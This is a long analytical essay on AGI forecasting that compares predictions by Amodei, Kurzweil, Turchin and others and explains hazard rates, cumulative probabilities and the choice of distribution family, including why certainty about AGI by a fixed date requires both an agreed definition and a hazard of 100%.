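# Does the Probability of Artificial General Intelligence Rise Each Year Until It Is Certain?

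## The claim and the event it concerns

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do virtually all cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, the term dates from around 2007, when the researcher Ben Goertzel contrasted it with narrow AI, such as a program that can play chess but do little else. People were forecasting AGI before it had that name. An AGI forecast gives the probability that AGI will arrive by a given date. Some forecasters hold that this probability grows every year until AGI is certain, or nearly certain, by a date they can name. The researcher Alexey Turchin, for example, gives a 99% probability of AGI by 2040.

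Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, is the most prominent person to speak in these terms. In February 2025, Anthropic published his statement on the AI summit that had just ended in Paris. He wrote that AI systems would come to resemble a new state of highly intelligent people, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He expected this "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)".

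Amodei's later statements leave more room for doubt. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, he wrote that such AI might be one or two years away but might also be "considerably further out". A month later, in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he put 90% on a country of geniuses within ten years and called that "about as certain as you can be". He attributed half of the remaining 10% to the general unpredictability of the world, for example if someone invades Taiwan, missiles destroy the chip factories and several AI companies fall into turmoil at once. The other half reflects his doubt about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He is almost sure, but not quite, that current training methods will carry over to such work. "Almost certainly"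 by 2030 and 90% by early 2036 are compatible if nearly all of the 90% falls before 2030. Otherwise, he had become less sure of 2030 over the course of a year. Patel remarked in the same interview that nobody disputes any longer that AGI will come this century.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil's dates are much older and have not changed. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* placed human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans with computers around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). According to the podcast network TWiT, he first named 2029 in 1999, when experts at a Stanford conference thought it would more likely take a century. He has since repeated the date on the podcast *Moonshots* (quoted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*). He said that AI would not convince people in 2026 but perhaps would in 2027 or 2028, and added, "By 2029, I think everyone will accept it."

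Kurzweil has been less consistent about what AGI means than about when it will arrive. In June 2024 he wrote to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that AGI still meant AI able to perform any cognitive task an educated human can, and that matching the best poets was a higher bar which might take longer; Marcus (2024) printed the email. He gave TWiT a stricter definition, a system that can do what an expert in every field can do, all at the same time. In an interview with *The Guardian*, quoted by ZME Science, he defined AGI as AI that does everything any human can do, only better. In the same answer he allowed that AI might trail the top humans at a few skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays, for some years after 2029. It is hard to see how both parts of that answer can be true. A system could meet the definition in the email by 2029 and still fall short of the one in *The Guardian*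 for years, but Kurzweil has predicted 2029 for both.

### From a prediction to a test

Anthropic at least described what it was predicting. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei had described this in a 2024 essay as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, with every tool available to a person working from a computer, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. The description is vivid, but it doesn't give anyone a way to judge whether the prediction was right.

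Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at an AI safety organisation, tried to supply one in late 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He asked what a system of that description could automate, and arrived at three things:

- It could run AI research with virtually no human help, at least about as fast as the field advances with human labour.
- Given enough context, it could take over nearly all the scientific research and development that people can do remotely, at any given company or laboratory in most relevant fields.
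- It could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies running to cover perhaps a quarter or more of such work in America.

Greenblatt counts the prediction as clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously cannot do any of these. Anthropic's phrasing ranged from "we expect" to "could", so he had to guess the probability it meant, and chose about 50%. He added that a forecaster who says 50% will often be wrong and that one miss should not count for too much. He himself put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, although he thought AI at least that capable was more likely than not within ten years.

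Under this test, the prediction would be neither clearly true nor clearly false if an AI could run AI research but could not do an accountant's job. Greenblatt also expects some difficulty in judging the outcome. Employees of AI companies could assess the item about AI research fairly easily, but the other two are harder to judge, and the public might have to wait for an answer if a company keeps its strongest systems private.

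Still, this is much better than having no test, as a dispute over a smaller prediction shows. In 2025 Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. When the time was up, Greenblatt believed that this had not happened. Amodei told Patel that it had, "at least at some places", including Anthropic, and that people had misread him. He called writing 90% of the lines a very weak criterion, far from doing 90% of a software engineer's tasks from end to end, and further still from a world that needs 90% fewer engineers. Both men knew the industry well, yet they disagreed about whether a numerical forecast had come true, even after its deadline had passed.

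### The milestones in use

Most forecasters predict events other than Amodei's. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a scale that runs from "minimal AGI" through "full AGI" to superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). The research group AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting events, and published its latest AGI results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts an Automated Coder. Others prefer to refer to transformative AI, which they define by its effects on the world.

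| Milestone | What has to be true | The yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | An artificial agent can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform | Ordinary people |
| HLMI | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Workers in all occupations, physical ones included |
| AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | A commercially available system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Strong professionals, at 2025 standards |
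| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs | One company's engineers |
| Transformative AI | AI brings change on the scale of a civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress | The world's rate of change |

Some of these concern what AI can do, and others what people have done with it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, separates three stages: capability, deployment and the transformation of society. Years can pass between stages. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of the full automation of labour by 2116.

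There is a simple rule for comparing milestones. If nothing can pass test A without also passing test B, then the probability of A by any date *t* cannot exceed the probability of B by that date:

P(A by *t*) ≤ P(B by *t*).

Legg's estimates are consistent with the rule. He gives minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expects full AGI, which covers the whole range of human cognition, including new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years later. Forecasts from two other groups seem to conflict with the rule. The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed put HLMI at 2047, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, answering in the spring of 2026, gave a median of 2050 for AGI as the institute defines it. HLMI looks like the harder event, since it covers every task, including physical work, and machines must cost no more than people. The comparison is not exact, because HLMI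 need not be on sale and its definition does not say how good the human workers are.

The 2050 estimate is also conditional. The institute first asked for the probability that more than half of its panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert answered 80%. It then asked which year this would happen, assuming it does. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance implied by the median year gives a probability of roughly 40% by 2050, not 50%. The median answer to the first question also leaves a 20% chance that this won't happen before 2100, which is hard to reconcile with Patel's remark that nobody disputes AGI by 2100.

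Different people answered the two surveys, so it is possible that no single forecaster broke the rule. But definitions evidently do not explain everything. Sarma and colleagues agree that much of the apparent disagreement about AGI comes from people forecasting different things, and that a substantial part remains when the definition and the evidence are the same. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives an example of each. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the economics-minded AI researcher Ege Erdil considered the same event, an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo thought it more than 50% likely and Erdil about 20%, which is a real disagreement. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but comparing that date with Kokotajlo's figure would make the two men look further apart than they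 are.

### Whether it has already happened

By December 2026, AI could do much of what people had once proposed as proof of general intelligence. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that within ten days in November, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about the prime numbers, and proofs that separate major complexity classes in algebra. They also helped settle a run of combinatorial conjectures, some of them for a 16-year-old who ran her own AI pipeline on a laptop. Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge produced the Riemann proof. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code to 76,000. Human researchers still choose the problems and supply the first strategies.

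Ordinary office work has been harder to automate. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. He thinks the models lack basic abilities to learn, which limits their productivity. Video games are another gap. Erdil expected AI to be able to beat any game on the Steam store in 2027.

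Even before the autumn's results, four scholars at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argued that current language models already qualify as AGI by reasonable standards. Their Comment appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. According to Johnson's account for the university, they argue that general intelligence can't require freedom from error or mastery of every field, since no person has either. It also doesn't require working the way a human brain does or surpassing human ability. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires adequate conversation; GPT-4.5 had passed for human 73% of the time in a Turing test, more often than the actual humans did. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several domains, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The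 top tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans ever achieve. The models had reached the lower two tiers, which was enough for Chen to conclude that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

Todd took up the same question when people online were calling Claude Code and GPT 5.3 AGI, and answered no. The most prominent definitions require AGI to match humans across the board, whereas current AI is superhuman at some cognitive tasks and worse than almost all humans at others. A different objection is to the way Chen and his co-authors judge people and language models alike by their outputs, as if both were black boxes. We took the concept of intelligence from humans, and engineers built the models to predict text, so the same output may be weaker evidence of intelligence in a model than in a person. This objection matters a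 good deal to anyone who asks whether a model has a mind, but less to most forecasters of AGI, whose milestones concern the work AI can do and its cost.

The *Nature* argument is strongest against definitions that no human could meet. It seems weakest on abilities that AI lacks and nearly every human has, such as learning a job over a few months. November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis surely belongs in the top tier, even with a mathematician involved, yet at the time a well-informed enthusiast still denied that the leading models could do the work of an office. AI has therefore not reached the tiers in order, which is awkward for both sides.

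The philosopher Toby Ord compares thresholds of this kind to the edge of a cloud. Hikers climb a mountain that rises through the clouds. After hours they notice a faint haze, which gradually thickens and later thins out. At no point could they have said that they had just entered the cloud, but in the end they all agree that they are standing above it. Ord thinks the word "cloud" was very useful when the hikers were planning their route, since it told them to bring ropes for the stretch with poor visibility, and became unhelpful only near the edge. He thinks we are now near such an edge with AGI. He would set the bar higher than the *Nature* article does, but grants that whether AGI has arrived is already debatable.

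The comparison with hikers in a mist is apt, except that AI's abilities are uneven. Mist thickens all around the hikers at once, so two who stand together will agree on how far they can see. AI is strong in mathematics and weaker in other areas, so two observers can agree on every fact about what it does and still disagree over whether it is AGI, because one gives more weight to proving theorems and the other to doing office jobs.

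### Why certainty needs an agreed test

One person can say that AGI has certainly already arrived while another gives it even odds by the middle of the century, and neither has to be mistaken about AI, because they may set different thresholds for what counts as AGI. This vagueness makes a forecast of 30% or 60% somewhat less precise, but it is more damaging to a claim that AGI is "certain by 2030."

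Suppose that someone has not settled what AGI means and gives equal weight to two readings. On the *Nature* article's reading it is already here, so its probability is 1. On the Forecasting Research Institute's it has a probability of roughly 0.4 by 2050. The chance that "AGI" has arrived by 2050 is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. With more readings the sum has the same form,

P(*t*) = w₁P₁(*t*) + w₂P₂(*t*) + …,

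where each w is the weight on one reading, the weights add up to one, and each P(*t*) on the right is the probability of arrival by date *t* on that reading. The total reaches 1 only if every reading that carries any weight has reached 1 as well. So a person can be certain of AGI by a given date in one of two ways: by being certain of it on the most demanding reading still in play, or by fixing on a single reading beforehand and saying which.

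A forecaster whose prediction allows several readings can wait for the date and then pick the one that came true. The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich publishes every autumn, is stricter than most. It grades its own predictions after a year, and a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them. Of its ten predictions from 2025, it marked two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. But the last of its nine predictions from October 2026 is just "AGI 2027", with no definition. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), reasonably asks what anyone will grade it against.

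Several people have tried to define in advance what would count as AGI. *A Definition of AGI* uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard, and bases its measure on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model that divides human cognition into separate abilities. This produces a score, but a system with a high score may still be unable to hold down a job. The Forecasting Research Institute lets a majority of its panel decide whether AGI has arrived. A vote gives a definite answer but changes the event slightly, because the panel might recognise AGI late or stay divided indefinitely, and the panel's 80% estimate has to allow for both.

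Kurzweil's remark that by 2029 everyone will accept AGI goes further than either, because he predicts both that AGI will arrive and that everyone will agree it has. Such agreement would be hard to reach, given that Todd and the *Nature* article reached opposite verdicts on much the same systems. But without it, 2029 could pass with both sides claiming to have been right, and his date would not be worth arguing about.

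Forecasters put numbers on these events in three ways. The first is to choose a reference class, a group of past projects or inventions that AGI might belong to, and use that group's success rate, which requires almost no knowledge of AI. The second is to extend a measured trend to the level that is supposedly enough. Kurzweil did this when, by his account to Science Friday, he guessed that matching a human takes about a trillion calculations per second and read the year 2029 off a chart of computing power per dollar. The third is to use expert judgment, by asking informed people for their probabilities and pooling the answers.

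## Four probabilities, and when one of them reaches certainty

All three methods produce a set of probabilities spread over future years. The claim that the chance of AGI "grows every year" could refer to any of four quantities, and only the cumulative probability is sure never to fall.

The cumulative probability is the probability, judged at one moment, that AGI will have arrived by a given date. In *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, for example, the careers charity 80,000 Hours puts the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%. For any event, the cumulative probability cannot fall as the date moves later. Every future in which AGI has arrived by 2035 is also one in which it has arrived by 2036.

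The yearly probability is the probability, judged today, that AGI arrives in one particular year. It is the amount that year adds to the cumulative probability. The yearly probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, so they can't keep growing forever. In *What's a good probability distribution family*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong about which curve to use for AGI forecasts, one participant with a median date of about 2030 said the probability peaks a bit before then and afterwards has "a long tapering tail".

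The hazard rate is the probability that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before then. The term comes from the study of deaths and breakdowns. Bartlett, Magirr and Morris (2026), in *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation*, describe the hazard in a medical trial as the rate of the event among patients who have not yet had it. The hazard is easy to confuse with the yearly probability. A newborn's yearly probability of dying at 105 is very low because hardly anyone lives that long, but the hazard at 105 is high because a person who has reached that age is quite likely to die within the year.

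All of these belong to a forecast made at one moment. A year later, the forecaster can also give a new probability for the same date, such as for AGI by 2035. This change is a revision, and it can raise or lower the probability.

Suppose that the hazard is 10% in every year, without end, and that everybody knows this.

| Year | Hazard rate | Yearly probability | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
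| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 9% | 19% |
| 3 | 10% | 8.1% | 27% |
| 10 | 10% | 3.9% | 65% |
| 22 | 10% | 1.1% | 90% |
| 44 | 10% | 0.1% | 99% |

The chance of AGI is constant, falling or rising, depending on the column. The yearly probability falls only because AGI will probably have arrived before the later years begin, so the fall is no reason for pessimism about AI.

The revised probability for a fixed date falls each year that AGI does not arrive. At the start, the probability of AGI by the end of year 10 is 65%. If a year passes without AGI, nine chances remain and the figure drops to 61%. After five such years it is 41%, and at the start of year 10 it is 10%, even though the forecaster has not changed their mind about AI. If AGI had arrived, the figure would have jumped to 100%. On average, the possible jump exactly balances the likely decline, since a forecaster who reasons well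 cannot expect in advance to revise upwards.

So the claim that the probability of AGI rises each year is nearly trivial if it is about the cumulative probability, and needs evidence if it is about any other. Whether the cumulative probability reaches certainty is a separate question that depends on the hazards.

### What the hazards have to add up to

For AGI to be still missing after *n* years, it has to fail to arrive in the first year, then in the second, and so on to the last. Multiplying the chances of these failures gives the probability that it has not arrived, and the cumulative probability F(*n*) is the rest:

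F(*n*) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ) = 1 − ∏(1 − hₖ),

where hₖ is the hazard in year *k*. The formula does not require the years to be independent of one another, because each hazard already takes it as given that the earlier years brought nothing.

F(*n*) equals one only if the product is zero, and a product of finitely many numbers is zero only if one of the numbers is. AGI is therefore certain by a named date only if the hazard in some year up to that date is 100%. Ten years in a row with a hazard of 90% would still leave one chance in ten billion that AGI had not arrived. That chance is negligible in practice, but the logic helps pin down what a claim of certainty means. A person who calls AGI certain by the end of 2040 has to name a year, 2040 or earlier, in which AGI is certain to arrive if it has not arrived before that year begins.

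The cumulative probability can also approach one without reaching it, as it does in the table. This happens if the hazards sum to infinity over all future years. Because 1 − h is never larger than e^(−h), the chance that AGI has still not arrived is at most e^(−S), where S is the sum of the hazards so far, and this bound approaches zero as S grows. If the sum over all future years is finite and no single hazard is 100%, then after some year the remaining hazards total less than one half. If AGI has not arrived by then, the chance that it ever will is also less than one half, so there is some probability that AGI never arrives.

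If the hazard starts at 10% and halves every year, the yearly hazards add up to only 20%. The cumulative probability goes from 10% to 14.5%, 16.6%, 17.7% and 18.2%, and keeps rising every year towards a limit of about 18.7%. A forecaster with this view could truthfully say that the cumulative probability of AGI will rise every year forever, and also that AGI will most likely never exist.

The cumulative probability of AGI can approach 100% even if the hazard falls every year. If the hazard is 1/10 in the first year, 1/11 in the second, 1/12 in the third and so on, the sum of the hazards is infinite and the cumulative probability after *n* years is *n*/(*n* + 9). It reaches 50% after 9 years, 90% after 81 and 99% after 891. AGI is then certain to arrive eventually, but it might not arrive within the lifetime of anyone now living.

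Could one find the ceiling from data? Medical statisticians have tried something similar with "cure models", in which some of the patients will never suffer the event, however long the doctors wait. The model gives those patients an event time of infinity. Translated to AGI, it says

F(*t*) = (1 − π) × G(*t*),

where π is the probability of never and G(*t*) is the cumulative probability on the assumption that AGI comes at some time. The ceiling is 1 − π.

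Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, show how wrong an estimate of the immune share can be. They simulated 5,000 patients, none of them immune, with a hazard that rose and fell in waves and came close to zero around years 2.5, 6.5 and 10.5. When they ended the follow-up between the second and third years, the curve had flattened. It passed standard tests for a plateau and for sufficient follow-up, and the fitted model put the immune share at 56% in one half of the sample and 54% in the other. When they extended the follow-up to between six and seven years, the estimate fell to about 25%.

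A field that goes through booms and winters might well have a hazard of this shape. Putter and Andersen had thousands of patients, whereas a forecaster of AGI has one history, in which the event has either not happened or is in dispute. Neither a quiet nor a busy period in AI research can therefore show whether there is a ceiling. Putter and Andersen prefer to ask what happens to the patients who never relapse, who may die of something else first, and to model that event alongside relapse. For AGI, the competing events would be ones such as a catastrophe or a lasting ban, so an estimate of the ceiling has to rest on arguments about them.

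### Turchin's forecast

People typically forecast AGI's arrival with a normal distribution, a symmetric bell curve centered on a date, such as 2040 plus or minus ten years. In the LessWrong discussion, Turchin said he thought this was wrong because "obviously AGI probability is growing exponentially", and he instead proposed a probability of 10% by 2030, 50% by 2035 and 99% by 2040.

Another participant objected that a cumulative probability P cannot grow exponentially forever, since it cannot exceed one. This participant suggested that the claim might still hold if "probability" meant the growth rate of P divided by P, (dP/dt)/P. That doesn't seem to work, because P would exceed one even sooner if its proportional growth rate kept increasing. Dividing instead by 1 − P, the probability that AGI has not yet arrived, does work. The result is the hazard rate, which has no upper limit when it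 is measured from instant to instant instead of year by year.

Turchin's figures make good sense as a statement about the hazard. Let H(*t*) be the cumulative hazard, the total that has built up by date *t*. It is related to the cumulative probability by

F(*t*) = 1 − e^(−H(*t*)), or H(*t*) = −ln(1 − F(*t*)).

| Date | Turchin's cumulative probability | Cumulative hazard | Growth over five years |
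|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 0.105 | |
| 2035 | 50% | 0.69 | 6.6 times |
| 2040 | 99% | 4.6 | 6.6 times |

The three percentages lie almost exactly on a single curve, on which the hazard doubles about every 22 months, even though they look like round guesses. This agrees well with the mechanism he described when the objector asked for one. He supposed that Moore's law holds, so that computing power doubles roughly every two years, and that the risk from AI is proportional to the computing power available, with an unknown coefficient. In such a model, he said, 99% is very near once the cumulative probability has reached 50%.

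He had worked on a similar model before, for global catastrophes in general. Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, start with a fixed number of actors who have access to a dangerous technology, each with a small probability *p* of causing disaster in a year. With *n* actors over *T* years, the probability of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nT*). This is again a constant hazard, and a single actor with a *p* of 10% gives 95% after 28 years. They then let the number of actors grow exponentially as the technology gets cheaper, and disaster goes from a negligible risk to practically inevitable in about a decade. They compare this with human ageing, in which the hazard of death also grows exponentially.

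They describe the number of actors as doubling every two years, but the formula they plotted multiplies it by about 2.7 in that time and includes another factor that grows with the date. As a result, their risk climbs from 1.4% to 98.7% in ten years. If the hazard doubled every two years, the same climb would take about 16 years.

The model has the considerable advantage that its results depend little on the starting value of *p*, which nobody knows. Shovelain and Turchin found that a tenfold change in that value moves the whole curve by only five years. If the model is applied to AGI, a forecaster could be badly wrong about how far away AGI is in terms of computing power and still be only a few years out. The probability rises from 10% to 99% over about five and a half doublings of the hazard, wherever the curve starts.

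Turchin drew a stronger conclusion than the model supports. He said it hardly matters whether one gives AI a 10% or a 90% chance in 2040, because the end will come during that decade either way. If these are cumulative probabilities and the hazard doubles every two years, 10% by 2040 puts the median date in 2045, while 90% by 2040 puts it in 2036. The second forecast makes arrival in the 2040s unlikely. Extending his curve also puts the chance that AGI has not arrived by 2045 below one in ten trillion. No argument about chips could justify that much confidence, which suggests that the formula leaves something out.

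As the objector pointed out, even if the hazard grows exponentially, we should be very unsure how fast, so the forecast should be a mixture of many exponential curves with a wide spread of growth rates. The objector thought such a mixture was highly unlikely to give 99% by 2040, given how little anyone knows about AGI. The growth rate is uncertain even for someone who trusts Moore's law completely, because it is only a guess that the hazard is proportional to computing power. If the hazard rose only with the square root of computing power, it would take twice as long to double.

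If the probability is 10% by 2030, Turchin's figure, the cumulative probability by 2040 depends heavily on how fast the cumulative hazard grows. It is 99% if the hazard doubles every 22 months, as Turchin has it, 34% if it doubles every five years, and 19% if it doubles every ten. With equal weight on each doubling time, the average is 51%, and it does not reach 99% until about 2080. Uncertainty about the growth rate therefore spreads the curve over decades, while an error in the coefficient shifts it by only a few years.

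*Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (Turchin, 2021) is more cautious than Turchin's forum comment. He still expects the probability to grow, writing that if AI is expected within a five-year period, it is more likely to come in the fifth year than in the first. He contrasts this with full-scale nuclear war, which analysts assume has a constant probability of around 1% a year. But he also expects a technological surprise about once a decade, which could speed AI up or slow it down, and concludes that trends should hold for the next few years but not for the next 10 to 20. He says his predictions give enough reason to worry about catastrophe but not enough "to be sure that AI will appear", which is hard to reconcile with a probability of 99% by 2040.

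### Why the hazard falls when nobody knows it

When forecasters are uncertain about the yearly hazard, their overall estimate of it falls over time, even if nothing about the world changes. A forecaster might be sure that the hazard is constant but not know its size. They give even odds to 30%, which assumes that present methods are nearly sufficient, and 1%, which assumes that something important is missing. Their overall estimate for the first year is the average of the two, 15.5%.

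Then AGI fails to arrive. If the hazard were 30%, a year without AGI had a 70% chance, and if it were 1%, a 99% chance, so the empty year counts in favour of the lower figure. After ten of them, the forecaster's weight on the 30% theory has fallen from one half to

(0.5 × 0.7¹⁰) / (0.5 × 0.7¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 3%,

and the overall hazard for the next year is 0.03 × 30% + 0.97 × 1%, or about 1.9%.

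| Years without AGI | Weight on the 30% theory | Hazard for the next year | Cumulative probability, judged at the outset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15.5% | 0% |
| 1 | 41% | 13.0% | 15.5% |
| 5 | 15% | 5.4% | 44% |
| 10 | 3% | 1.9% | 53% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 59% |

A second forecaster who knew the hazard to be 15.5% in every year would also give AGI a 15.5% chance of arriving next year. But this forecaster's probability that AGI had arrived would reach 99% after 28 years, compared with about 390 years for the uncertain forecaster.

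Bartlett and colleagues give a medical example in which half of the patients carry an undiscovered genetic risk factor and have a hazard of 0.5, while the rest have a hazard of 0.1. The overall hazard starts at 0.3 and falls because the carriers die sooner, although each patient's own hazard stays the same. By the fifth year, only 12% of the survivors in the untreated group are carriers. Bartlett and colleagues warn against treating the overall hazard as that of any individual. The warning also applies to AGI, where the overall hazard is an average across theories about one world rather than across patients. An overall hazard of 5.4% after five years isn't the hazard on either theory. Someone who watched the figure decline might think that AI research was slowing down, when the forecaster had only learnt which kind of world they were probably in.

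The effect grows stronger as the lower probability approaches zero. If we replace the 1% theory with one in which AGI never comes, the overall hazard falls towards zero and the cumulative probability levels off at 50%.

This effect also applies to a hazard that grows exponentially. *Measuring and modeling interventions in aging* describes it in laboratory animals, where the rise in a population's hazard progressively slows when individuals differ in ways that nobody has measured. Most AI companies rely on similar methods, so if those methods cannot produce AGI, the companies will fail together. Shovelain and Turchin's formula does not account for this, because it treats the actors as independent, so that more actors always means more chances.

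Turchin called the coefficient between computing power and risk unknown. If we represent that uncertainty with an exponential distribution, in which larger values are steadily less likely, and average over it, the odds on AGI, F/(1 − F), grow by a constant factor. The cumulative probability then follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that levels off as it nears one. Turchin also referred to a "very steep logistic curve" in his 2021 paper, and in the LessWrong discussion he suggested using odds to keep the probability below one.

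However, his figures do not lie on it. Odds of 1 to 9 in 2030 and even odds in 2035 mean the odds grow ninefold in five years, which gives 9 to 1, or 90%, in 2040. The probability reaches 99% in mid-2045. The hazard levels off at around 36% a year instead of growing without limit. So even if he is right about the growth rate, uncertainty about the coefficient alone makes the chance of no AGI by 2040 ten times as large as he said.

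### The tails of the common curves

Most forecasters fit a standard family of distributions to one or two dates they believe in, rather than building their curve from hazards. The choice of family then determines the tail, the probability left over for very late dates, even if the forecaster hasn't thought about it.

A normal distribution is symmetric, so AGI is as likely to arrive ten years before the median as ten years after it. Its hazard rises without limit, and its late tail is extremely thin. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows the bell curve, so taking twice as long as the median is as likely as taking half as long. Its hazard rises at first and later declines. A log-logistic distribution looks much the same in the middle but has heavier tails, and the odds that AGI has arrived grow as a power of the waiting time. In a Pareto distribution that starts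 from today, the hazard is highest now and then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the time that has passed.

The uncertain forecaster of the previous example can also produce a Pareto curve. If the forecaster spreads the weight over all possible constant hazards, again following an exponential distribution, the chance that AGI has not arrived by time *t* is exactly 1/(1 + *kt*), where *k* is the average hazard. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives this result, due to Sozou, in a discussion of how far to discount a future reward that might be lost in the meantime. The hazards of 1/10, 1/11 and 1/12 are the case where *k* is 1/9.

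In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) chose a Pareto distribution partly because they took the hazard to be constant but unknown. They were forecasting how long it will take until researchers have a clear idea of how much further progress AGI requires, not when AGI itself will arrive. They compared that point to a plane starting to taxi towards the runway. In the conclusion printed in *New Paper*, the announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), they say that a Pareto distribution calls for much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed distribution with the same median, such as a normal distribution.

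The next table fits all four families to the same two beliefs, a 50% chance of AGI within ten years and a 90% chance within fifty.

| Family | Chance of AGI in the first year | Chance that it takes over 100 years | Time until 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.2% | 0.2% | 83 years |
| Log-normal | 3.3% | 3.3% | 186 years |
| Pareto | 7.7% | 3.3% | 193 years |
| Log-logistic | 4.1% | 4.1% | 290 years |

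The normal curve is a poor choice here because it puts 37% of its probability before today, when by assumption AGI had not arrived. It suits only a forecaster who is confident of the date to within a few years. The Pareto row illustrates Fallenstein and Mennen's point about the short term, giving the first year more than twice the probability that the log-normal curve does. The most striking difference is in the last column, where four forecasters who agree on both dates could differ by two centuries over when AGI is 99% certain, because of their choice of curve, which many people make for convenience.

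*What's a good probability distribution family* did not settle on one family. One participant thought the log-normal was a good first guess but had tails that were too small at both ends, and suggested the log-logistic. Another wanted a mixture of log-normals, and a third noted that AI Impacts had used a gamma distribution for its 2022 survey. The Erlang distribution, a close relative of the gamma, gives the time until a fixed number of random events have all happened. If AGI needs two breakthroughs in succession, each with the same constant hazard, then the hazard of AGI starts at zero, since nobody can make both at once, and climbs towards that of a single breakthrough. The hazard can therefore rise without Moore's law, but only up to a limit.

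The defender of the log-logistic also guessed that the best possible forecast, built from hardware, economics and algorithms, would beat a simple family of distributions by only one or two bits, where each bit means giving twice as much probability to what actually happens. That may be right, but the score depends on the probability near the date when AGI arrives. If AGI arrives near the middle of the curve, we will learn almost nothing from the score about whether the forecaster was right about when the probability reaches 99%.

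The curves in all four families also tend to 100%, because even where the hazard falls, it falls slowly enough that its sum over time is infinite. A forecaster who fits a log-normal to two dates has therefore assumed that AGI will come eventually. To allow for the possibility that it never comes, the forecaster has to multiply the whole curve by a ceiling below one, and the two dates give no information about how high that ceiling should be.

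### What a "two-year timeline" means

If there is any chance that AGI never arrives, its expected arrival date is not a usable number. The expected date is the average of all possible arrival dates, weighted by probability, and a future without AGI has no date to include. Counting that future as an infinite wait makes the average infinite, even if its probability is one in a million.

In *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* (LessWrong, April 2026), Koby Lewis notes that people in the field often say in conversation that they have "a two-year timeline" without explaining what is two years away. Lewis first took this to mean the expected date, then realized it couldn't mean that for anyone who thinks a catastrophe might come first or governments might enforce an indefinite ban. That leaves the conditional mean, which is the average over only those futures in which AGI arrives, and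 the median, which is the date by which AGI is more likely than not to have arrived. Lewis guesses that most people mean the median, since the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, the research group Epoch AI and the AI Impacts survey all use it. One reader commented that they usually think of the mode, the single most likely date, which tends to make timelines sound shorter.

With a constant hazard of 10% a year, the most likely year is the first, the median falls in the seventh year and the mean wait is ten years. Suppose instead that there is a 20% probability that AGI never arrives, and the probabilities of all the arrival years are scaled down to fit. The most likely year is still the first, and the mean wait given that AGI arrives is still ten years, but the median moves to the tenth year and the unconditional mean becomes infinite. If the probability that AGI never arrives is above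 50%, there is no median date either.

The average wait for AGI can be infinite even if AGI is certain to arrive eventually. With hazards of 1/10, 1/11, 1/12 and so on, for example, late arrival dates are likely enough to make the average infinite.

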